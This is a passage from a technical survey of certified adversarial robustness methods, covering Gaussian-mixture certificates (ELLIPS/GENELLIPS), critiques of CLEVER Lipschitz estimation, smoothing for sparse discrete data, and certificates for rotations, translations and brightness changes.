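Emmanouilidis and colleagues use a pretrained network to turn each image into a list of features and model the features of each class as a Gaussian distribution, rather than fitting boxes to pixel values. The class means and covariance matrices give, for each class, a set that contains most of it, and they also give a classifier with a simple certificate.

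### Ellipsoids that contain a class

The general theory requires a set for each class that contains most of the class and that few members of other classes come near. For a Gaussian class, the natural choice is the ellipsoid of points whose Mahalanobis distance from the mean is at most r, because no other set of the same volume contains more of the class.

Whitening turns the class into standard Gaussian noise, whose squared length follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The share a of the class that lies outside the ellipsoid is the probability that this squared length exceeds r². In two dimensions, a = e^(−r²/2).

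The theory also requires the share b of each class that lies within 2t of another class's ellipsoid, where t is the perturbation length. If s is the other class's smallest standard deviation in any direction, a step of Euclidean length 2t has a Mahalanobis length of at most 2t/s. All points within 2t of the ellipsoid therefore lie in a larger ellipsoid, whose Mahalanobis radius is r + 2t/s instead of r. Some classifier then withstands every perturbation of length t with an error of at most a + b.

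Emmanouilidis and colleagues calculate b from a noncentral chi-squared distribution. Their formula is correct only if the classes share a covariance matrix, because otherwise whitening one class doesn't whiten the other. They also use the ellipsoid's volume to test whether any robust classifier can exist, but the theorem behind this test assumes bounded inputs, and Gaussian data are unbounded.

Suppose two equally common classes in the plane have means (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and variance 1 in every direction. With r = 2, 13.5% of each class lies outside its ellipse. For t = 0.25, about 5% of each class lies in the other's enlarged ellipse, so the theory guarantees an accuracy of about 82% under attack. Other values of r raise this to 84% at most. A straight boundary halfway between the means achieves 96%, so the guarantee is loose even in this simple case.

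### The ELLIPS classifier

The classifier, called ELLIPS, gives class k the score

−(x − μ_k)ᵀΣ_k⁻¹(x − μ_k) − ln det Σ_k + 2 ln π_k,

where μ_k is the mean of the class, Σ_k its covariance matrix and π_k its share of all inputs. The first term is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean. The second lowers the score of widely spread classes, and the third raises the score of common ones. If the Gaussian model is correct, the class with the highest score is the most probable one. Statisticians call this method quadratic discriminant analysis.

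Let A be the top class at x, B its rival, and m the margin between their scores. After a perturbation δ, the margin is exactly

m − 2v·δ + δᵀWδ,

where v = Σ_A⁻¹(x − μ_A) − Σ_B⁻¹(x − μ_B) and W = Σ_B⁻¹ − Σ_A⁻¹. With c = ‖v‖₂, the linear term lowers the margin by at most 2c‖δ‖₂. The quadratic term lowers it by at most λ‖δ‖₂², where −λ is the smallest eigenvalue of W, or λ = 0 if W has no negative eigenvalue. The margin therefore stays positive as long as

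‖δ‖₂ < R = m / (c + √(c² + λm)).

λ depends on how the two covariance matrices differ. If they are equal, the boundary is flat, λ is zero, and R = m/(2c) is the exact distance to the boundary. If A has a smaller variance than B in some direction, λ is positive and reduces the radius, because moving far enough in that direction favours B. If A's variance is at least as large as B's in every direction, the quadratic term can only favour A, and the formula leaves it out.

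With more than two classes, Emmanouilidis and colleagues combine the smallest m with the largest c and the largest λ, even if these come from different rival classes. Calculating R for each rival class and taking the smallest R would be just as valid and would never give a smaller radius.

The certificate follows from algebra, so it holds for whatever means and covariances the classifier stores. If the data aren't Gaussian or the estimates are poor, accuracy may drop, but the radius in feature space is still correct.

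#### Two classes in the plane

The table continues the example with means (−2, 0) and (2, 0). In the last two rows, class B, on the right, has variance 4 in the second feature, and all other variances are still 1.

| Variance of B in feature 2 | Input | Predicted class | m | c | λ | R | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0) | A | 8.00 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | A | 9.39 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 1.17 |
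| 4 | (1, 0) | B | 6.61 | 4 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

In the second row, the formula combines the worst direction for the linear term (right) with the worst direction for the quadratic term (up or down). No single perturbation is worst for both terms, so R is slightly smaller than necessary.

The same input can move 3.5 straight up before the prediction changes, and any distance to the left without changing it. The covariances shape the decision boundary, but the certified region is again a 2-norm ball, so the certificate does not cover the extra distance in other directions.

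### From features to images

In GENELLIPS, the method of Emmanouilidis and colleagues for images, an encoder h computes features h(x), which ELLIPS then classifies. If h stretches distances near x by at most a factor L, a certified radius of R in feature space becomes R/L for the image, as with the feature maps of Pfrommer and colleagues. (In the printed theorem, L divides only part of the formula, but in the proof it divides all of it.) With R = 1.07 and L = 4, the image's certified radius is 0.27, provided that L is valid throughout the ball of that radius around x.

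L limits how far the features move, but not in which direction. Replacing the ball in feature space with a larger ellipsoid would therefore help little unless one also knew how the encoder maps different directions.

The encoder is FARE-4, a version of the image model CLIP made more robust by adversarial training. Emmanouilidis and colleagues keep its weights fixed and train a small network on top that outputs 128 features. One part of the training loss separates the classes into different low-dimensional subspaces, and another pushes each class towards equal variance in all directions. For ImageNet, a third part penalises differences from a Gaussian distribution.

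The equal-variance term affects the radius. If a class has a standard deviation of only 0.1 in some direction, Σ⁻¹ has an eigenvalue of 100 in that direction, so a small movement along it changes the score a lot. But equal variances remove much of the directional structure that ELLIPS could otherwise use.

#### When the features are only nearly Gaussian

Let P be the actual distribution of the features and Q the fitted Gaussian mixture. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much P differs from Q. If this divergence is at most ε, then by Pinsker's inequality the probabilities of any set under P and Q differ by at most √(ε/2). Emmanouilidis and colleagues apply this to the set of certified points and conclude that certified accuracy under P is at most √(ε/2) lower than under Q.

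This loss grows quickly for small ε. A divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of up to 10 percentage points, and at 2 the bound is vacuous. Small errors also add up across features. If 128 independent features each contribute a divergence of 0.001, the total is 0.128 and the loss can reach 25 points.

The proof also does not account for the labels. Swapping the labels of two classes would leave the distribution of the features unchanged, but the classifier would get both classes wrong. The bound holds for certified accuracy only if ε measures the divergence between the joint distributions of features and labels.

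Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that all classes in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pass Mardia's test, which checks whether the skewness and the heaviness of the tails are consistent with a Gaussian. They don't measure the divergence, and passing the test doesn't show that it is small, because distributions can differ in many other ways. The accuracies below don't depend on this bound, since they come from real test images.

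### Results

The synthetic tests used Gaussian classes in the plane, with their means in a circle. In every setting, ELLIPS had a higher certified accuracy than the general theory guarantees. Its certified accuracy was also close to its accuracy under a standard gradient attack, so the certificate is nearly tight in these tests. *Certifiably Robust Classifiers for Gaussian Mixtures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, an earlier draft of the paper, also reports that ELLIPS had higher certified accuracy than randomized smoothing with up to 100,000 noisy copies. These tests suit ELLIPS unusually well because its model of the data is exactly right.

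On CIFAR-10, the paper compares GENELLIPS with smoothed classifiers, including SmoothAdv, which is a single network, and DRT, which trains several networks to make different mistakes. The table gives accuracy in percent at each 2-norm radius.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENELLIPS | 90.1 | 84.5 | 78.2 | 40.5 |
| SmoothAdv | 86.2 | 81.0 | 54.4 | 34.8 |
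| DRT, Gaussian noise | 81.4 | 70.4 | 57.8 | 34.4 |
| DRT with SmoothAdv | 72.6 | 67.2 | 60.2 | 39.4 |

GENELLIPS leads at every radius, by 18 percentage points at 0.5. But the comparison leaves out methods that remove the smoothing noise with a diffusion model, which do best on ImageNet:

| Method | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure (repeated diffusion denoising) | 67.0 | 42.2 | 36.5 |
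| Pretrained diffusion denoiser | 54.3 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| GENELLIPS | 45.7 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| Best method without diffusion | 45.0 | 30.4 | – |
| Randomized smoothing | – | – | 3.0 |

DensePure is 21 points ahead of GENELLIPS at radius 1.0 and 11 points ahead at 2.0. The simpler diffusion method is also ahead of GENELLIPS at 1.0, but not at 2.0. GENELLIPS is 9 to 13 times as fast as these two methods, but only about 10% faster than ordinary smoothing. Its formula for R takes almost no time to calculate, so most of the 2.7 minutes is probably spent estimating L.

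All the other methods in these tables use randomized smoothing, whose radii have a known error rate for any network. GENELLIPS has no such guarantee, because its estimate of L may be too low.

### How CLEVER estimates the Lipschitz constant

Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate L with CLEVER, a method that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed to score the robustness of large networks. It works on a function with a single output, the difference between two class scores. Within a ball around x, the Lipschitz constant of such a function is the largest dual norm of its gradient. CLEVER estimates this maximum in three steps:

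1. Draw random points from the ball, compute the gradient's norm at each and keep the largest. In the original experiments, each batch had 1,024 points.
2. Repeat this for many batches (500 in the experiments).
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and use its upper endpoint as the estimate of L.

Under some conditions, extreme value theory justifies this choice of distribution for the maxima of large batches of values that have an upper limit. The fitted endpoint can lie above every sampled value, so it is usually a better estimate of that limit than the largest sample. Weng and colleagues also found that the distribution fitted the maxima well for nearly all images.

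Even if a model fits the samples well, there may be a steep region that none of them hit. If such a region fills 0.1% of the ball, 1,000 random points miss it with a probability of 37%. The region can be far smaller in high dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, less than 10⁻¹⁹⁰ of a ball's volume lies within 60 degrees of any given direction, so random points practically never fall near the direction an attacker would choose.

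According to the earlier draft, the estimate uses 1,000 samples and a confidence level of 99.9%. Randomized smoothing has a confidence bound on vote shares that holds for every classifier, but there is no such bound on the maximum of an unknown function. The 99.9% is therefore meaningful only if the fitted distribution also describes the unsampled slopes.

### Criticism of CLEVER

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) makes the main objection to CLEVER, that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Its counterexample rounds every input value to one of many closely spaced levels and passes the result to an ordinary, vulnerable network. The output changes only in jumps, and the gradient is zero between them. Because the gradient is zero at the randomly sampled points, CLEVER treats the network as constant and rates it extremely robust.

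CLEVER is meant for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with short, steep ramps. Making the ramps shorter raises the true Lipschitz constant but also makes the samples less likely to land on one. He added that rounding errors can have a similar effect, and that users of CLEVER get no warning when this happens.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network works and can therefore ignore the rounding step when computing gradients. They tested this on an ImageNet network with two such steps, coarser colours and JPEG compression, and neither raised the scores. Their reply answers the rounding example but not the main objection, and it still describes the score as an estimated lower bound.

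CLEVER scores were sometimes too high in the original experiments. For 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, an attack fooled the ImageNet network Inception-v3 with a perturbation smaller than the score. For two other networks, the share was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues say that the differences between the scores and the perturbation sizes were fairly small. They used 512,000 gradients for each score, about 500 times as many samples as the draft reports for GENELLIPS.

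There is also evidence that CLEVER is usually close. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared it with a method that gives proven bounds on small networks. CLEVER's estimates were about 1% too low on average, but one was about 127 when the constant should have been close to the neighbouring values, which were below 4. That overestimate was on the safe side, but it could be detected only by comparison with the proven bounds.

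Later work doesn't treat CLEVER as a proof either. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats Goodfellow's point that CLEVER has a soundness problem, and *LipBaB* (2021) calls it a heuristic.

#### Many outputs and a limited ball

GENELLIPS raises a further difficulty because its encoder has 128 outputs. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) shows that the constant then depends on the largest factor by which the matrix of all the derivatives can stretch a perturbation, so the gradient of a single output isn't enough. If each output had the same Lipschitz constant, the constant for all 128 together could be up to √128 ≈ 11 times as large. Emmanouilidis and colleagues don't explain how they adapted CLEVER to this case.

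The estimate also applies only within the ball the samples came from. For this reason, CLEVER caps its score at the ball's radius (*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, 2018), and GENELLIPS needs the same cap.

### Are the image radii certified?

The radius in feature space is certified, but the radius for the image is an estimate. The figures for GENELLIPS are therefore estimates of certified accuracy, and comparing them directly with those for smoothing is misleading. An attack could show that some image radii are too large by finding adversarial examples inside them, but Emmanouilidis and colleagues report no attacks on the image classifiers.

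The ranking is sensitive to errors in L. If the true constant were twice the estimate for every image, all the radii would halve. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy at radius 0.5 would then fall from 78.2% to 40.5%, the figure now reported for radius 1.0, and would be below that of all three smoothing methods in the table. On ImageNet, the accuracy at radius 1.0 would fall from 45.7% to 31.1%. The method does not rule out errors this large, though nobody has shown that they occur.

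A proven upper bound on L would make the certificate valid, but it is hard to obtain. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can closely approximate the local Lipschitz constant of every ReLU network in the 1-norm or the max-norm. Their exact method can take exponential time, and they don't expect it to work for very large image classifiers. Upper bounds that are faster to compute are often too loose to be useful.

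GENELLIPS could also be the base classifier for randomized smoothing, which would give a valid statistical certificate without estimating L. The radius would then depend on how GENELLIPS classifies noisy images, so the closed-form margin would no longer be needed. Most of the speed advantage over the diffusion methods could remain, but the published accuracies would not apply to the smoothed classifier.

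## Discrete features and known symmetries

Projected smoothing and ELLIPS estimate the structure of the data from examples. Certificates can also use structure that is known in advance, such as the fact that a word is either in a document or not, or that a chair is still a chair when rotated.

### Separate counts of additions and deletions

Many inputs are long lists of zeros and ones with very few ones. Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 scientific papers, is a typical case. Each paper has 2,879 word indicators, of which about 51 are 1, and citations link about one pair of papers in 500. The natural way to measure a perturbation of such inputs is to count the entries that change.

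Earlier smoothing methods for such data flipped every entry with the same probability, which ruins sparse inputs. Flipping each possible link in Cora-ML with probability 0.01 gives the average paper 28 false neighbours, compared with about 6 real ones. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) therefore uses two probabilities. A 0 becomes a 1 with probability p₊, and a 1 becomes a 0 with probability p₋. The certificate also has separate limits for additions (0 to 1) and deletions (1 to 0), within which the prediction can't change.

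#### The worst-case classifier

Let x be the input, x̃ a changed version of it, and p the probability that the base classifier returns class A on a noisy copy of x. The certificate is the lowest probability of A at x̃ that is compatible with p:

1. Keep only the entries in which x and x̃ differ. The noise treats all other entries identically at both inputs, so they cancel out.
2. For each possible noisy outcome in these entries, divide its probability under x by its probability under x̃.
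3. Assign outcomes to A in order of this ratio, highest first, until their total probability under x is p. These outcomes are common around x but rare around x̃, so this is the worst case.
4. Add up the probabilities of the same outcomes under x̃. If the total is above one half, no base classifier with this p can lose the vote at x̃.

Suppose p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 and p = 0.95. For one addition, the changed entry is 0 in x and 1 in x̃:

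| Entry in the noisy copy | Probability under x | Probability under x̃ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.025 |

The first outcome is large enough to hold all of A's 0.95, so the worst-case probability is 0.95/1.65 = 0.58 after one addition and 0.95/1.65² = 0.35 after two. The certificate therefore covers one addition but not two.

For deletions, by contrast, a surviving 1 is forty times as likely under x as under x̃, so the worst case assigns outcomes with a surviving 1 to A first. The other classes' 0.05 then lies entirely in the outcome where every deleted entry is 0, and each deletion multiplies the probability of that outcome under x̃, relative to x, by 1.65. A's probability is therefore at least 1 − 0.05 × 1.65² = 0.86 after two deletions, 0.63 after four and 0.39 after five, so the certificate covers up to four deletions.

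An addition thus divides A's probability by 1.65, while a deletion multiplies the other classes' probability by 1.65. When p is close to 1, a deletion lowers A's probability far less than an addition does. Allowing more changes of one kind also leaves room for fewer of the other. One addition and two deletions leave a worst-case probability of 0.53, but a third deletion reduces it to 0.48.

This noise depends on the input because it flips ones and zeros with different probabilities. The certificate is still sound and needs no memory, because these two probabilities are the same for every input and step 2 uses the actual noise distributions at both x and x̃.

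#### Results on citation networks

Bojchevski and colleagues mainly certified graph neural networks, which classify each paper from its own words and those of the papers linked to it. They used a million noisy copies and an error rate of 0.01. They also bounded the runner-up class's probability, which usually certifies slightly more than the rule above. The table gives the average number of certified changes to the word indicators for one such network on Cora-ML.

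| Noise | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| p₊ = p₋ = 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Keep a random 20% of entries, hide the rest | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₊ = 0, p₋ = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

With p₊ = p₋ = 0.1, a noisy paper contains about 283 false words and 46 real ones, and any larger equal probability lowers accuracy too much. Separate probabilities allow far more deletion noise. In the last row, the noise never adds words, which helps with deletions but limits the certified additions to three. The worst-case classifier returns A only when all the added words vanish from a noisy copy, which happens with probability 0.8 for one added word and 0.41 for four.

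The averages include papers that the network misclassifies, so they don't measure certified accuracy. They also come from different smoothed classifiers. But among the settings with separate probabilities that Bojchevski and colleagues compared in detail, accuracy varied by at most 2 percentage points, so the larger counts probably don't come from a useless classifier.

Changes to links are harder to protect against than changes to words, and added links are the hardest. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that most papers have few links, so a few false links to papers of another class are enough to mislead the network. The noise also makes added links hard to certify. In an experiment that allowed changes to both words and links, they had to set p₊ for the links to 0.00002, with p₋ = 0.4. A false link then survives in 60% of the noisy copies of the attacked graph but almost never appears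 in copies of the original, so the original votes provide almost no information about its effect. By the four-step rule, certifying a single added link requires p to be above 0.99998.

A certificate against deletions can also protect against an attacker who adds links. If the received graph contains two false links, deleting them recovers the clean graph, so a certificate for two deletions guarantees the same prediction for both graphs. Noise that only deletes links certified considerably more deletions, so it suits this threat.

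An earlier certificate for an unsmoothed graph network uses the network's weights. It covered somewhat more added words than smoothing did, but smoothing did slightly better on deleted words.

#### Speed and later work

The certificate is fast because all outcomes with the same number of flips among the changed entries have the same ratio. With a additions and b deletions, it checks only a + b + 1 groups of outcomes, regardless of the graph's size. An earlier method needed up to (d + 1)² groups for d entries.

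A version for entries with more than two values matched that method's certified accuracy on ImageNet with 256 brightness levels, which was 54% for one changed value and 18% for seven. Calculating the certificate took 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days, not counting the time spent on the noisy copies, which both methods need.

The ordering argument is still standard. Zargarbashi and colleagues restate it for smoothing noise in general, where a threshold on the ratio of probabilities again defines the worst classifier. Later improvements mostly change the noise or use more knowledge of the classifier, which Bojchevski and colleagues had identified as missing. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) describes two examples for graphs. One certifies many predictions together by using the fact that each depends on only a limited part of the graph.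 The other covers attackers who control every feature of several nodes, by using the way graph networks pass messages between neighbours. *AdaptDel* (2025) makes the rate of random deletions adaptable instead of fixed.

### Classifiers that ignore rotation or translation

Schuchardt and Günnemann study inputs made up of points in space, such as laser scans or the atoms of a molecule. Researchers often build classifiers for such data to be invariant, meaning that moving or rotating the whole object can't change the output.

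If a base classifier is invariant to rotations of a point cloud, smoothing it with isotropic Gaussian noise preserves that invariance, because rotating a noisy cloud gives the same distribution as adding noise to the rotated cloud. The same holds for translation, reflection and reordering the points.

Suppose ordinary smoothing certifies a ball of radius r around the point cloud X. If a motion that never changes the classifier's prediction brings another cloud X′ into this ball, then X′ must have the same prediction as X. The certified region therefore contains the ball and every cloud reachable from it by such motions.

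#### Translation

The best translation moves the changed cloud back by the average displacement of its points, so only the remainder after subtracting this average is compared with r. For example, if r = 0.64 and two points on a line move by 3.0 and 3.2, the perturbation has length 4.39, far outside the ball. Subtracting the average of 3.1 leaves (−0.1, 0.1), which has length 0.14, so the certificate covers the perturbation.

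The certified region is an unbounded cylinder, as with projected smoothing. It extends without limit along shifts of the whole cloud, which by design don't change the classifier's output.

Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that this certificate is tight, meaning that no larger region follows from p and translation invariance alone. The worst-case classifier for ordinary smoothing has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. Once the average displacement is removed from the perturbation, translating the whole cloud moves it parallel to this boundary. The worst-case classifier is therefore itself translation-invariant, so assuming invariance doesn't rule it out.

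#### Rotation

For rotation, the method finds the rotation that brings X′ closest to X and checks whether the remaining distance is less than r. This certificate isn't tight, because rotation invariance rules out the old worst case, a classifier with a flat boundary, which changes its answer when the cloud is rotated. Schuchardt and Günnemann derive the new worst case and prove that its probability of A is strictly higher than the old one's whenever X′ isn't a rotated copy of X.

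The tight certificate can cover substantially larger perturbations than the simpler one. In one calculation, the cloud's coordinates have a total 2-norm of 0.01, the noise has σ = 0.5, and p is 0.8. The attacker enlarges the cloud without rotating it, so the simpler certificate has no rotation to undo and covers perturbations only up to about 0.4, while the tight one covers them up to 0.73. However, noise this strong completely hides the cloud, and the advantage shrinks as the cloud grows relative to the noise.

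Real point clouds are in the second situation. Schuchardt and Günnemann tested classifiers on MNIST digits, converted to points in the plane, and on ModelNet40, a set of 3D computer models of 40 kinds of object. The clouds had average 2-norms of 10.67 and 19.17, while σ had to stay small to keep accuracy above 50%. The classifiers centred each cloud, aligned it with its principal components and averaged their scores over all the poses the alignment left open.

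In one experiment, σ was 0.1, and each cloud received a random perturbation of length 0.1 followed by a rotation of up to 10 degrees. Ordinary smoothing certified almost nothing from 2 degrees onwards, because a 2-degree rotation moves an average digit by about 0.37, and 10,000 noisy copies at this σ can't certify a radius above 0.32. With the invariance-aware certificates, the certified share hardly depended on the angle. The tight certificate was no better than the simpler one, and its guaranteed lower bound certified no additional samples, so in practice undoing the rotation gives the whole benefit.

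These guarantees require exact invariance. If a network was only trained on rotated examples, its output may still change under some rotations, and the argument then fails. Exact invariance can also be undesirable. A classifier that ignores all rotations can't distinguish a 6 from a 9 if one is the other upside down, and the certificate covers the half-turn between them.

### Ranges of a known transformation

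Most image classifiers aren't invariant to rotation or changes in brightness, and complete invariance may not be the goal. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) instead certifies robustness to a limited range of a known transformation, such as all rotations of up to 30 degrees.

#### Brightness

Adding the same amount b to every value of an image makes it brighter or darker. The images reachable in this way form a straight line in pixel space. For an ImageNet image with values between 0 and 1, the change at b = 0.4 has a 2-norm of 155. Gaussian pixel noise with σ = 1 can't certify a radius above 3.8 with 100,000 noisy copies, so it can't cover this change.

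Li and colleagues add a single random number with standard deviation σ to all the values at once. Two brightness changes a and b in a row are equivalent to one change of a + b, so the ordinary Gaussian argument applies to the brightness parameter alone. The prediction stays the same for every change a with

|a| < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.4, certifying changes of up to 0.4 requires p above 0.84. This is easy because the noisy copies are still clear photographs. On ImageNet, the method certified 70.0% of images for changes of up to 0.4 in either direction, with an ordinary accuracy of 72.2%. An undefended network's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 18.4% under attack.

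The guarantee assumes that brightened pixel values can exceed 1, but image files usually cap them at 1. If a value of 0.9 rises by 0.4, the file stores 1, and darkening by 0.4 then gives 0.6 instead of 0.9. The combined effect of two changes is then no longer their sum, so the proof doesn't cover the stored image.

The certified set also has no thickness. It contains the brighter image, but not the brighter image with one altered pixel.

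#### Rotation of pixel images

Rotating a pixel image means computing new pixel values by interpolation, so two turns of 15 degrees don't give exactly the same image as one turn of 30. Smoothing over the angle therefore doesn't give a valid certificate. Li and colleagues cover the curve of rotated images with small balls:

1. Rotate the image by many angles spread evenly over the range (556 in one CIFAR-10 setting).
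2. Smooth the classifier with ordinary Gaussian pixel noise and compute a certified radius around each rotated image. Let R be the smallest, provided that the predictions all agree.
3. Compute an upper bound M on the distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest sampled one. To do this, they measure the distances at a finer set of angles and use a Lipschitz constant to bound them in between.
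4. If M is less than R, the balls cover the whole curve, so the prediction is the same for every angle.

These balls also cover extra pixel changes of length up to R − M. On ImageNet, the method certified 26.8% of images for rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with brightness changes of up to 0.2. Allowing an extra pixel perturbation with a 2-norm of 0.05 lowered this to 26.6%.

For rotation alone, the figure was 30.4%. Pixel noise reduced ordinary accuracy to 46.2%. Under the strongest attacks tested, the smoothed classifier was right on 37.8% of images and the undefended network on 37.0%, so smoothing provided a proof but hardly any additional resistance to these attacks.

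#### Newer figures

The newest directly comparable result for brightness is in *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023), which reports 69% for its method and 68% for TSS over the same range on ImageNet. There has therefore been little progress since Li and colleagues' 70.0%. *General Lipschitz* reports a larger gain for shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction, with 49% against 28% for TSS. But Li and colleagues had already reported 50.0% for all shifts of up to 100 pixels, which include these, so the gain may reflect a weak rerun of TSS.

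Korzh and colleagues' approach handles more combinations of transformations. But where no formula is available, it estimates parts of the certificate by sampling and interpolation, and the published algorithm does not account for the resulting error. Those certificates are closer to estimates, like the Lipschitz constants in GENELLIPS, than to proofs.

For rotation, recent work favours deterministic methods, which apply to the network itself. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) bounds each pixel's value above and below with straight lines, as functions of the angle. The lines are fitted to sampled angles, then shifted by a margin large enough that they hold at every angle in between. A standard verifier checks all images between the lines. This version runs on GPUs and is up to 526 times as fast as the method it builds on.

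*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) reports the most recent rotation figures. For camera rolls of 0 to 5 degrees, which rotate the image, it certified 69% of CIFAR-10 cases and 61% of MNIST cases, but none on a traffic-sign dataset, where many checks timed out. Tilting the camera up or down by the same angle reduced the CIFAR-10 figure to 10%. TSS had certified 70.6% on CIFAR-10 for rotations of up to 10 degrees either way, a range four times as wide. But it used a smoothed classifier trained for the purpose, so the two results don't show which method is stronger.

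All these methods need an exact description of the transformation, unlike the neighbour-shaped noise of Niazi and colleagues, which takes its directions from the data. Some changes have no convenient formula. *GSmooth* (2022) trains a second network to imitate transformations such as zoom blur and certifies the imitation, so its guarantee for real zoom blur depends on how accurate the imitation is. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes changes in words, such as making the food in a picture rounder, and certifies intervals over which the prediction stays the same. There is no standard measure of how round the food should look, so checking that the intervals correspond to the intended change relies partly on visual inspection.
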